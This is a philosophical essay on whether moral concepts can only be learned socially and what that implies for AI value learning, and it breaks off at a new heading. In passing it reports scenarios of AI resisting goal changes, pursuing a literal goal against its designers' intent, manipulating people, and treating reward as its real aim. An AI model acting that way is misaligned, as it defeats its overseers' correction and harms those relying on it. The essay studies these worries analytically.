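# Whether moral concepts can only be acquired through social interaction, and what this means for machines that learn values

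## What does it mean to say that moral concepts are learned socially?

Moral concepts are the concepts people use to judge conduct or character, such as wrong, fair, cruel and promise. Children learn them while living among other people, and some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers think they cannot be acquired any other way. In *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, Joel Janhonen (2023) applies this idea to machines, arguing that many of the morally important concepts an agent needs are "social and only graspable with social capability and skill". If that is right, a machine would have to learn human values through something like an upbringing, rather than receive them from engineers as a list.

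A social concept is a concept of something that exists only because people have shared practices, expectations or institutions, such as a promise or an insult. A broken leg, by contrast, would exist without them. A norm is a shared expectation about how one ought to behave in a given situation, and a sanction is any response that rewards keeping a norm or penalises breaking it, such as a frown or a fine. Socialisation is the process by which a newcomer takes on the norms and values of a group by living in it. Much of it consists of participation, meaning social interaction in which the learner acts, gets an answer or a correction, and can answer back. Someone who only watches or reads does not participate in this sense, however much they take in.

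### The value-loading problem

The worry about machines owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20* states Bostrom's value-loading problem as "how do you cause an AI to pursue your goals?" The obvious answer is for the designers to write the values in directly, which is called value specification. Since nobody can list every situation a machine might encounter, they would need a general formula, such as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome.

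Suppose a programmer wants the formula to favour happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in arithmetic and memory addresses. If the definition uses other abstract words, such as "enjoyment" or "fulfilment", those must be defined too. Bostrom compares this to eyesight, which feels effortless only because people never notice the enormous computation behind it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, repeats Bostrom's observation that philosophers do not even agree on how to paraphrase happiness in equally abstract terms, let alone in code. Timing is also a problem, because a simple system may be unable to represent any human value, while a very capable one may resist changes to its existing goals.

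Bostrom offers a deliberately simplified model of how people acquire values, which he calls associative value accretion. People start life with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with dispositions to form further preferences in response to experience. For instance, they might tend to start wanting what the people around them value and reward. Caring about a loved one's well-being requires a concept of a person and a concept of well-being. DNA does not contain these concepts, but it contains instructions for a brain that will form them over several years in a normal human environment. Something inborn must then make values settle on those concepts rather than on unrelated objects. Similarly, genes give the chicks of some birds a disposition to stay close to a suitable moving object, and experience determines which object.

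Accretion needs a starting point because, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*, a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Bostrom doubted that engineers could copy the human mechanism, which evolved over a very long time and probably fits human brains closely, but he left open whether an artificial substitute might work.

Accretion, as Bostrom describes it, involves two separate processes: forming a concept and attaching value to it. His account doesn't specify how much forming a concept depends on other people, because a "normal human environment" includes both people, such as parents and playmates, and physical surroundings, such as stairs and weather. Janhonen fills this gap.

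### From failed lists to socialisation

Set out in steps, with the conclusion at full strength, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that acts among people has to take account of what people find morally important.
2. Nobody can write all of that down in advance as rules, a list or a formula.
3. The agent therefore has to acquire values from experience, from people or from records.
4. It can attach importance only to things it has concepts of.
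5. Many of the concepts it needs are social, and only an agent with social ability and skill can grasp them.
6. Socialisation is the one process known to give a learner both these concepts and a sense of how much they matter.
7. So a machine that is to hold human values must go through socialisation, or through something that does the same work.

Janhonen's claims are usually more cautious than step 7. Janhonen concludes that reasoning alone cannot deliver human values, so researchers should explore other approaches. Janhonen would still build in a few absolute prohibitions from the start, such as one on killing. Step 7 is the version worth testing, though, because few people would dispute the more cautious one.

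Janhonen's grounds for step 2 also differ from Bostrom's. Bostrom points to the difficulty of translation into code, while Janhonen relies on social intuitionism, a theory in moral psychology which holds that people judge mostly by quick feeling and find their reasons afterwards. If that theory is correct, even a perfect translation of the reasons people give would miss much of what drives their judgements. Someone who rejects the theory can still accept step 2 on Bostrom's grounds.

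The weak point is the inference from the failure of lists to the conclusion that only socialisation is left. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes several technical alternatives to a list. A machine could imitate a human expert. It could infer what people were trying to achieve from large records of their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Or designers could let many simulated agents interact and keep the ones that behave best. The first two methods do not require the machine to take part in social life, and in the third the simulated agents would interact only with one another. Step 5 is needed to exclude these alternatives, but it is a claim about concepts that the failure of lists does not support.

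Gabriel warns that people can be mistaken about what is right, and this applies to values learned through socialisation too. A machine that learned exactly what its society values would also learn that society's mistakes.

### Four readings of the claim

"Moral concepts are learned socially" can mean at least four things.

On the *developmental* reading, the claim is that human children do in fact acquire their moral concepts by living with others. Hardly anyone denies this, but very little about machines follows from it. Nearly every child learns to count from other people too, but that does not show that a creature on its own could never work out how to count.

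The *necessity* reading is much stronger because it excludes every other route for every possible learner. A single good counterexample would refute it. Janhonen observes that socialisation has until now been the only way to produce an agent that behaves as others approve. That is fair, but it shows only that socialisation works, since until recently nobody had another method to try.

The *partial* reading restricts the claim to some moral concepts, as Janhonen's word "many" suggests. Social concepts are the natural candidates, but it takes a further argument to show that only a social creature can learn them. Historians understand what a medieval vassal did in swearing homage to a lord, though no living historian has sworn it in earnest. A defender will reply that historians have been socialised themselves, and have made and broken promises. This is a good reply, and it explains why machines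 are interesting cases, since they might be the first readers of the historical record who have not been socialised.

On the *participation* reading, a learner who absorbed every novel, court report and online quarrel, all of them records of social life, but never dealt with anybody would not have learned socially in the sense that matters. Janhonen leans this way, suggesting that a learner may be able to internalise values only through bodily experience and active social involvement. In 2023 Janhonen considered the knowledge of text-based AI systems superficial because it rested on statistics and not on dealings with people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, takes the opposite side. He would have designers name a set of admirable people, all dead, and instruct the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine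 would know these people from their biographies. Davis notes that this method, which involves no participation, parallels one of the ways people gain a moral sense.

The dispute matters because of how engineers build current systems. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values) that learns to predict text. In the first stage, called pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text, which gives it records of social life but no participation in it. Developers usually then train the model further to behave as an assistant. Human-feedback training, which happens at this later stage, strengthens the kinds of answer that people, or a second model that imitates their ratings, rate highly. It often uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Human-feedback training comes somewhat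 closer to social participation, since the model acts and people respond, but a rating is a limited response and the model cannot discuss it with the rater.

Someone can combine these readings by holding that nobody could grasp what a promise is without having given and received a few, but that anyone who can see can grasp harm. Janhonen's sentence is also ambiguous in another way, because it requires social *ability*, which is different from social contact. A hermit may be better at reading people than a child in a crowded household.

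### Grasping, applying and caring

Understanding a moral concept, applying it correctly in new cases, and caring about what it describes are different things, and each can be present where another is missing. People arguing about machines and morality easily shift from one to another.

Arvan, in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes "inhuman" artificial moral agents, which learn or carry out moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way people do. People can also apply a moral concept with little or no grasp of it. Janhonen's example is insider trading, the use of confidential information to profit on shares. To be angry at an insider trader for the right reasons, a person needs many related concepts. Until they have them, they go by how others react, and they will condemn the right cases as long as there is somebody to copy. Correct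 verdicts on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence of understanding, and unfamiliar cases make a better test. A person can also understand a concept but misapply it, as when a traveller who knows what rudeness is still offends people at dinner.

People who write about AI are alarmed by the idea of a machine that understands moral concepts but doesn't care about them. Davis remarks that a machine skilled at manipulating people would need a good understanding of what they consider moral. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that understands its designers meant something different from the goal they wrote, but pursues the goal as written anyway.

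This exposes a difficulty in the seven-step argument. The value-loading problem is about caring, or how to make a machine pursue a value, while Janhonen's sentence about social concepts is about grasping them. Step 4 connects the two in only one direction. A machine needs some representation of fairness to pursue it, but it can have that representation without pursuing fairness. Davis thought this gap was small, and found it hard to see what technical difficulty would remain once a machine understood human morality.

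Even if a machine needs social interaction to grasp what a promise is, reinforcement learning gives some reason to think that the interaction might not make it keep promises. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) says that a trained agent will typically have learned the strategy that maximises its reward signal and, "if all goes well", will thereby have learned to achieve the user's goal. Petersen illustrates the gap between the two with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It learned to treat its queen as valuable, but it will give the queen up whenever that wins the game. On Bostrom's account, every reinforcement learner is in this position, because its final goal is always reward and it learns only to estimate better what leads to reward. A machine that learned about promises from people's approval might likewise keep them only when doing so earns approval.

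### Harm, promise and rudeness

Harm, promises and rudeness are useful test cases because social life plays a different part in each. Harm is largely visible in its effects. A burned hand blisters and an injured dog limps, whatever anyone thinks about it. A promise exists only because of a social practice. Someone who says "I promise" takes on a new obligation, which no examination of the sounds or the speaker's body would reveal. Rudeness depends on local convention, so keeping one's shoes on indoors gives offence in some homes and goes unnoticed in others.

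| Reading | Harm | Promise | Rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Children learn it partly from other people's reactions to injury | Children learn it by making promises and having to keep them | Children learn it from local corrections, so their ideas differ from place to place |
| Necessity | A solitary observer acquires an idea of damage, never of harm as a moral matter | No solitary learner acquires it | No solitary learner acquires it |
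| Partial | A solitary observer can acquire it | It requires social learning | It requires social learning |
| Participation (if it covers all moral concepts) | Reading about injuries and complaints is not enough | A learner who has only read about promises goes wrong where someone with experience of them would not | A learner may know the etiquette book and still lack the concept |

Harm is a difficult case for the view that moral concepts can only be learned socially, because a solitary observer could apparently notice it. Defenders of the view can reply that this observer has noticed damage but nothing moral yet, because seeing harm as a *wrong* takes other people. This may be partly right. But if they count as moral only what a learner gets from others, their claim becomes true by definition, and no evidence about children or machines could bear on it.

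Promise and rudeness look alike in the table, but a machine's failure to understand them would mean different things. The rules of promising are fairly general, and people have written about them at great length. If a machine had read all of that and still misunderstood promises, this would strongly support the participation reading. Rudeness varies from household to household and written accounts of it go out of date, so a machine might fail only because it lacked local information, as a well-brought-up foreigner does. That failure would support the participation reading only if it persisted after someone had told the machine the local rules.

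## Do philosophical accounts of concepts require the learner to take part in a social practice?

Janhonen claims that only a socially capable agent can grasp social concepts. The failure of lists does not establish this, so the claim needs an argument about concepts. Philosophers have offered several that might support it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules apply to every concept, while John McDowell's argument concerns evaluative words such as "cruel", Stephen Darwall's concerns obligation and blame, and John Searle's concerns institutions such as promising.

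A philosophical account of concepts could establish either that nobody could have a concept unless some community behaved in a certain way, or that the learner must join that community's practice. Only the second conclusion would rule out a machine acquiring the concept by reading. For example, there would be no checkmate if nobody had ever played chess, but a person can learn what checkmate is from a rule book without ever playing.

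### Following a rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who can write out the even numbers and has passed tests up to 1000. When told to carry on, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes this continues the series in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

The example challenges a natural view of meaning that McDowell (1984) calls contractual in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*. On this view, learning a word obliges a person to judge and speak in certain definite ways whenever the word comes up later. People usually meet such obligations without thinking, and Wright (2007) asks how a rule actually guides them.

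Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Take someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past sums fit plus, but they fit "quus" equally well, a function that gives the same results as plus for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125, but their past answers do not settle why 125 is right and 5 is wrong. An instruction in the person's head would not settle it either, because it too could be interpreted in an odd way. Nor do the person's dispositions, which include dispositions to make mistakes, and so show what the person will say but not what the person ought to say. Kripke's answer to this problem appeals to the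 person's community.

1. To have a concept is to be subject to a standard, by which some future uses would be mistakes.
2. No fact about one individual, considered alone, fixes that standard.
3. A community can provide one, by counting people as having the concept when their answers agree closely enough with everyone else's.
4. So it makes sense to credit someone with a concept only in relation to a community.

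Kripke's argument is about a person "considered alone", but he allows that a physically isolated person can follow rules. If Robinson Crusoe does sums on his island, other people can apply their own tests to him and count him as adding. So the argument requires a community with standards, but it doesn't require Crusoe to interact with it.

Some philosophers reject even that much. According to McGinn, McDowell objects that if people's inclinations decide what counts as correct in a new case, nobody can mean anything at all. The view also creates a problem in ethics, because if agreement fixed what "fair" applies to, a community that agreed in calling slavery fair could not be mistaken. Gabriel's warning about learning a society's errors would then make no sense.

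The argument is also too general to help Janhonen much, because it applies to "plus" as well as "promise". Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts this consequence and holds that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. That position is consistent, but calculators add correctly, so whatever they lack on this view doesn't affect their answers. The view therefore gives no reason yet to expect a machine to make mistakes about promises.

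### Thick concepts seen from outside

McDowell's own argument, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), bears more directly on moral words. Its usual illustration is the thick concept, which describes and evaluates at once, as cruel, tactful and courageous do. McDowell was attacking non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, held that "kind" picks out a describable sort of behaviour and adds approval to it. If so, McDowell replied, an outsider could learn which actions a community calls kind without ever wondering why its members admire them. As an argument about learning, McDowell's doubt comes to this:

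1. The actions that fall under a thick concept may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this shapelessness.
2. An outsider who ignores the community's reasons for caring has only non-evaluative features to go by.
3. To apply the word to new cases, a learner must pick up what the old cases have in common.
4. So this outsider could not master the word.

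This demands less involvement than people often suppose. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, points to the passage in which McDowell says that the outsider need not share the community's admiration. McDowell only finds it implausible that the outsider could achieve mastery "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Bernard Williams likewise thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people would use a thick word, as long as the observer grasped its evaluative point in imagination. An ethnographer could do that by observing the community without joining its activities.

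Blomberg complains that nobody has explained the difference between sharing a value and grasping its point in imagination. The complaint is fair, and it is pressing for machines because this difference is similar to the one between grasping a concept and caring about what it refers to. Bergqvist partly answers it by reading Williams as saying that thick concepts give reasons only to people who endorse them. On this reading, an ethnographer may know exactly what a clan counts as dishonour but have no reason to avoid it.

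Hare thought the whole argument weak. He wrote that someone who has no esteem for kindness can still recognise what others call kind and predict that they will extend the word to a slightly different case. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes "kind" has a purely descriptive sense to extrapolate from, which McDowell denies. Intuitions conflict about whether such an outsider could make these predictions, and no one has tested this experimentally.

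Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that an outsider's success in applying a concept as insiders do could be either impossible or only very unlikely. Suppose that an act is tactful if and only if it has some non-evaluative property T and is good because it has T. If T covers exactly the right acts, an outsider can copy the insiders by looking for T. But the word's meaning might specify only the general sort of feature that makes an act tactful, such as one related to concern for other people's feelings, and leave the particular features open. A full list of those features would then exist, but no speaker could recite it, and an outsider would be very unlikely to find it, though finding it would not be impossible. That difference hardly matters for a human visitor who has only a few months, but it might matter a great deal for a machine that has read more conversations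 than any person could have in a lifetime.

Shapelessness also may not be specific to values. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that many non-evaluative terms may apply to things that share no similarity anyone could state without using the term. For example, the states that count as pain or belief may have nothing in common that can be described in non-psychological words. Väyrynen also finds no direct argument in the literature that values are shapeless, and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea.

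### The pattern reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use an argument about learning against shapelessness, the view that right actions have nothing in common at the descriptive level. People meet a finite number of actions that others call right or wrong, and then judge new ones. If shapelessness were true, those examples couldn't teach them how to judge new cases. Since people do learn from the examples, there must be a pattern, however complicated, that a finite mind can pick up.

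Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the example of a broken promise in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People judge the act wrong when told that someone broke a promise. They change their minds when told that breaking it saved a life, then return to their first judgement on learning that many more people died as a result. At each step, a plain description of events changes the moral judgement. A defender of McDowell can say that learners pick up a pattern that is visible only in evaluative terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that learners can access an act's evaluative features only through its ordinary ones, so the pattern must show up to some extent in those ordinary features. *Shapelessness and predication* defends the shapelessness thesis against them but leaves open whether it is true.

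Cuneo and Reisner (2019), in *The Projectability Challenge to Moral Naturalism*, object that a pattern only an ideal reasoner could detect would not explain how ordinary people judge new cases. In one of their examples, a man spies on a neighbour and does nothing with what he finds. His cousin has always believed that only harmful acts are wrong, but on hearing of the spying decides that this harmless act is wrong too. Cuneo and Reisner think people cannot sort such cases using natural concepts alone, because natural features are too numerous and varied and their moral significance can reverse. For example, bowing to a superior may show respect on one occasion and be a deep insult on another.

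Their objection concerns people with human limits, so, like the example of the outsider who is merely unlikely to succeed, it leaves open whether a machine could acquire the concept. Blomberg reports that Jonathan Dancy, himself a critic of moral principles, went further in 1998, arguing that connectionist models, an earlier generation of neural networks, make it at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. If he is right, a learner can still acquire a shapeless concept from examples even though people cannot write it down as a rule. This would support Janhonen's case against lists but remove one reason for thinking that socialisation is the only alternative.

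Without a community that calls some acts tactful, there would be no examples and no pattern of use to learn. The reply therefore depends on a social practice, but it gives no reason to think the learner must belong to it.

### Claims, authority and accountability

Suppose one passenger on a train is standing on another's foot. To get the foot moved, the passenger in pain can point out that pain is bad, which would give anyone nearby a reason to help end it. Or they can demand that the other passenger step off, as someone entitled to make that demand. This example is adapted from Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He calls the reason given by such a demand "second-personal". It holds between a person who may make the claim and a person who must answer to it.

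Darwall starts from the premise that the notions of a valid claim, authority and accountability depend on one another. A valid claim presupposes the authority to make it. That authority presupposes that the other person is accountable for complying, and being accountable means being answerable to those with the authority to make the claim. Darwall adds that no fact stated without any of these notions can yield one of them. The badness of a pain, however great, does not by itself give anyone a right to complain. Wrongness and obligation belong to the same set of interdependent notions, because on Darwall's account a wrong act is one for which the moral community may hold people accountable. It follows that a learner who has none of these concepts could not build them from concepts of pain, preference or benefit. The learner would have to acquire them together, by coming to see things as someone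 who makes and acknowledges claims.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has built an account of children's morality on this idea, which seems to call for a social upbringing. But Darwall's own argument concerns the structure of the concepts. He does not require anyone to voice the demand, since a passenger who suffers in silence still has a claim. People can also address demands to themselves, as they do when they feel guilty. Even the moral community need not be an actual group. So the argument requires a point of view, but it doesn't strictly show that a practice must exist, let alone that the learner must join one.

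Other concepts form closed circles too. In chess, "check" and "king" cannot be explained without each other, yet people learn both from the same page. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1970 how a theory can introduce several new terms at once, by stating how they relate to each other and to things the reader already understands. Someone could perhaps learn about claims and accountability this way, from thousands of descriptions of complaints, apologies, excuses and pardons. Darwall's defender will say that a reader who had never resented anything would get only the outline, like a person blind from birth who knows that orange lies between red and yellow. That is a serious worry, but it is about feeling rather than social participation, since a lonely person can feel resentment.

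### The rules that make a promise

Searle begins by distinguishing regulative rules, which govern activities that would exist without them, from constitutive rules, which create the activities they govern. People would eat without table manners, but there would be no chess without the rules of chess. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) Searle uses them to explain institutional facts. For example, a piece of paper counts as a banknote because people collectively accept that it does.

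A well-known derivation, which Searle published in 1964, applies the idea to promising:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

The move from step 1 to step 2 requires suitable circumstances (for example, Jones must not be rehearsing a play) and a constitutive rule that saying these words counts as taking on an obligation. Later steps assume that nothing cancels the debt, such as Smith letting Jones off. The argument about concepts adds two premises. The first is that promises exist only because people collectively accept the rule. The second is that nobody understands promising without understanding that the words bind the speaker because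 of that acceptance. A learner therefore needs some access to a practice of promising, either directly or through records.

In "The Promising Game" (1964), Hare replied to the derivation by arguing that nobody can get from Jones's words to the conclusion that Jones *ought* to pay without endorsing the institution of promising. A visitor who thinks promising is a silly custom can say only that these people consider Jones bound. Hare had a different purpose, but his argument is useful here because the visitor surely understands what a promise is without being committed to the practice. The visitor may even predict who will be angry when Jones fails to pay.

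A reader might learn a good deal about promising from Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), which sets out nine conditions for a sincere promise. One is that the hearer would prefer the speaker to do what is promised, which is why "I promise I'll burn your house down" is a threat. A newcomer could study these conditions like the rules of a game. It is harder to learn from a list when an old promise has lapsed, or when it would be petty to press someone to keep one.

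Some philosophers deny that promises need an institution. Liberman (2020) sorts current theories of promising into three families. Conventionalists such as David Hume and John Rawls tie promising to reputation and to a shared practice. T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations that the promisor deliberately raised. A more recent group of theories treats promising as the exercise of a basic power to create obligations. If Scanlon is right, two travellers with no common language or customs could bind themselves by gestures, one agreeing to keep watch tonight and the other tomorrow. An observer would have to grasp trust and reliance, which are social, to understand the obligation, but there would be no institution to join.

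### Borrowing a word and playing one side of the game

People understand many of their concepts badly. Tyler Burge's 1979 paper "Individualism and the Mental" describes a patient who tells a doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. This cannot be true, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Yet the patient has a false belief about *arthritis*, not a true belief about some other ailment, because he means by the word what his community means. He accepts the doctor's correction. Relying in this way on people who know better how a word applies is called semantic deference, and it allows a person to share a concept without having mastered it.

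Patrick Butlin applied the idea to machines in "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), arguing that a pure language model, which performs only linguistic tasks, does not represent the objects and properties that people talk about. A chatbot that performs tasks in the world beyond language might represent them, even if its only input is text, and could then share human concepts through deference. An assistant that books a table or repairs a program is therefore a better candidate for sharing human concepts than a system that only continues a document. A system could meet Butlin's condition without any upbringing, because the condition concerns what the system does.

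Deference is harder with moral words. The patient can defer to doctors, but there is no comparable profession for "cruel", and competent speakers disagree about it. Someone who deferred in every case would resemble the person in Janhonen's example who condemns insider traders by copying others, and would have the concept only in a minimal sense. Deference shows that a beginner can start using a moral concept before understanding it well, but it does not explain how the beginner improves.

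Fenoglio would deny that a language model gets even this far. Drawing on Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom, a philosopher who explains meaning in terms of giving and asking for reasons, Fenoglio describes conversation with a language model as a game defined by three conditions. Only people decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on it, and the output has no standing until a person takes it up. Greater capability would not change this, because a speaker takes part fully only if others can challenge it, penalise it and withdraw its entitlement to be believed.

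Fenoglio writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." This position is consistent, but it limits what the argument can show. If no behaviour could show that a machine had joined the practice, then its failure to join doesn't imply that it will misbehave. Even if a machine judged every difficult case about promises better than a magistrate, that would not count against the theory. Fenoglio has a good point about responsibility, since suing a language model would achieve nothing. Treating understanding as a matter of standing too is a further step, and human cases count against it. An exile whom nobody holds to account still knows what betrayal is. Similarly, the sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" to describe people who can talk fluently about a practice they don't carry out.

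At the opposite extreme, *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) treats a concept as the whole set of links by which one experience picks out others. A child gradually links the word "fairness" to effort, reward and norms of behaviour, and Pock and colleagues see the adjustment of a model's internal values during training as the same sort of process. They conclude that a language model already grasps morality "in concept" before anyone trains it to behave well. But their definition sets no standard for the quality of the links, so a model could satisfy it by connecting "promise" to all the right words and still misjudge unusual promises.

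### Reason and private attention

Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements come from reason, and so apply to any rational being, human or not. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant has him ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. The man can work out, with no one there to correct him, that if everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them and his own plan would be impossible.

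The man in Kant's example already understands what a promise is, what borrowing is, and how lenders react to liars. A machine that could reason as well as he does might still need socialisation to learn those concepts. Kant's test yields a verdict about promising but presupposes the concept. G. W. F. Hegel similarly objected that the test rules out theft only if one already assumes an institution of property. Kant's theory therefore challenges the idea that *wrong* needs a social source, but not Searle's account of *promise*. Kant also thought that children need help to develop reason, and said in his lectures on education that human beings become human only through upbringing.

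Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds the young woman good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, and at times rude. She behaves very correctly and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has since emigrated or died, so the two can no longer interact. The mother-in-law admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

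No one corrects the mother-in-law or answers her, and her outward behaviour stays the same, but Murdoch insists that she has been morally active throughout. If Murdoch is right, a person's understanding of a moral concept can deepen without interaction. The mother-in-law did learn words such as "rude" and "spontaneous" from other people, and Murdoch thought people learn such words by attending to things together. Her example therefore counts against the view that moral understanding requires continued participation in a social practice, but it leaves open whether participation is needed at the start. Murdoch did not oppose McDowell's argument either. According to Roberts, Williams first heard the idea behind it from Murdoch and Philippa Foot, at a seminar in the 1950s.

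### Which readings the arguments support

Kripke's communal argument, if it works, supports a version of the necessity reading, because no learner of any kind could have a concept of harm, promise or rudeness without a community's standards. But it applies equally to all three concepts, and it doesn't require the learner ever to meet the community, whereas people who recommend socialising machines have a much more demanding requirement in mind.

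Shapelessness, the idea that no non-evaluative description picks out the things an evaluative concept applies to, supports the partial reading. Rudeness is the best example. A doctor could describe bodily harm without evaluating anything, but no description of a bow's angle will reveal whether the bow is rude. To tell, a learner has to work out what the people present care about, and a patient foreigner may do that very well by watching, without taking part.

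Searle's argument also supports the partial reading, but for promises. It doesn't apply to harm, which needs no institution, and it applies less clearly to rudeness, since Searle's example of a regulative rule was etiquette, which governs dealings that people would have with one another anyway.

Darwall's argument comes closest to the participation reading, and it covers cases of harm that Searle's cannot. Darwall's circle includes the thoughts that somebody *wronged* a burned person, who may now demand an apology, that only Smith can release Jones from his promise, and that a snubbed guest is entitled to take offence. People address claims to one another, so making and answering them is an obvious way to learn what claims are, but Darwall's argument does not show that it is the only way. A learner might take up the standpoint in imagination, though whether it could do so without ever having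 made a claim on anybody is a factual question about learners.

The developmental reading gets no support from any of these arguments, because an analysis of concepts cannot establish how children in fact acquire them.

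## How do children acquire moral concepts?

Developmental psychologists agree that children learn what words like "wrong", "unfair" and "mean" mean while growing up among other people, but they disagree about what those people contribute. A playmate might be an equal to bargain with, a victim whose tears show the effect of a shove, or a partner who is counting on help. Adults might teach moral concepts or just reveal their values through their reactions. Nativists believe that evolution supplies part of a child's moral knowledge and that other people mainly fill in local details. The answer affects what a machine would need, because a learner can see a victim's tears by watching but has to interact with someone to bargain.

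### Bargaining over marbles

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget laid the foundations of this research in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He asked children to teach him to play marbles, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger children thought their elders had made the rules and nobody could change them, while older children thought players could change a rule if they all agreed. Answers about lying changed in a similar way. According to *Moral Development and Education*, an overview of this work, younger children told Piaget that lies were "naughty words" and could rarely say why telling them was wrong, except that it was forbidden. Older children could explain that lying differs from making a mistake because it means deceiving someone.

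Piaget called the younger children's outlook heteronomous, which means taking one's rules from others, and the later outlook autonomous. He attributed the change partly to intellectual growth and partly to interaction with peers. A small child can't negotiate with a parent, but two children of the same age have no authority over each other, so to keep playing they have to explain themselves, listen, and agree on rules. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, notes that Piaget gave these dealings with peers more credit than adult influence. His theory therefore requires full participation, including the chance to answer back. On this view, a child who only received corrections from adults would learn to obey without discovering why people have rules.

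In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to adolescents. He interviewed 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons rather than their verdicts. He eventually described six stages, from fear of punishment, through a wish for approval and respect for the law, to principles of justice. He thought social life moves children through the stages by making them look at a dispute from other people's positions, which he called role-taking.

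Interviews like these favour children who explain themselves well. A five-year-old who can say only that lies are naughty may still be able to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Later researchers therefore asked children simpler questions and found much more understanding at much younger ages.

### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas to school

Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci argued that Piaget had treated moral rules and social conventions as one kind of rule. In Turiel's social domain theory, children build separate concepts of morality and convention because they encounter each in a different kind of interaction. If a boy hits a girl, she cries or hits him back, whether or not the school has a rule about hitting. If he comes to school in his pyjamas, nothing happens until somebody who knows the custom laughs or objects.

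Nucci and Turiel (1976) looked for this difference in preschools among children aged three to five. Their early results covered 98 occasions in four schools when a child broke a moral or conventional rule. They concluded that the victim's response gives the offender essential information about the injustice of the act, so even a very young child can work out some morality without an adult explaining it.

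Researchers devised the moral/conventional task to test whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. An experimenter describes or shows a child breaking a rule, then asks how bad it was and whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), experimenters may also ask whether the rule applies to everyone everywhere and how the child would justify it. People tend to justify rules they treat as moral by mentioning harm, justice or rights, and rules they treat as conventional by mentioning local custom or the smooth running of the group.

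In 1981 Judith Smetana gave a version of the task to 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five, using ten pictures of preschool misbehaviour. The children judged the moral offences more serious and more deserving of punishment than the conventional ones. They were also more likely to say the moral offences would be wrong even without a rule. These results are hard to reconcile with Piaget's claim that children begin to understand the nature of conventions at about the age of twelve.

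Piaget was partly right about authority, though, because who is behind a rule matters to children as well as what kind of rule it is. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson told stories to 129 children aged four to nine and varied whether an adult or a child had invented, broken or changed the rule. The children thought it less acceptable for a child than for an adult to break or change a rule, and they considered conventions invented by adults harder to change than those invented by children.

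Another doubt is that the early studies used a narrow range of moral offences. Almost all had an obvious victim, and most could happen in a playground. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports how adults judged less familiar harms, such as a ship's officer whipping a sailor. Many were readier to accept the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago, when it was common practice. Their judgement of a harmful act depended on what was accepted at the time, as judgements about breaches of convention are supposed to. Preschoolers can probably sort clear cases, but they don't need a general concept of morality to do so. They may just know that hurting people is bad in a way that wearing pyjamas is not.

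Turiel's theory also requires less of the learner than Piaget's. A child has to find out what hitting does to people, and can do so by hitting someone or by watching another child do it. For harm, at least, social domain theory gives a reason to think that a learner needs to observe victims, but no clear reason to think that the learner must have hurt anyone.

### Joint commitments and the game of daxing

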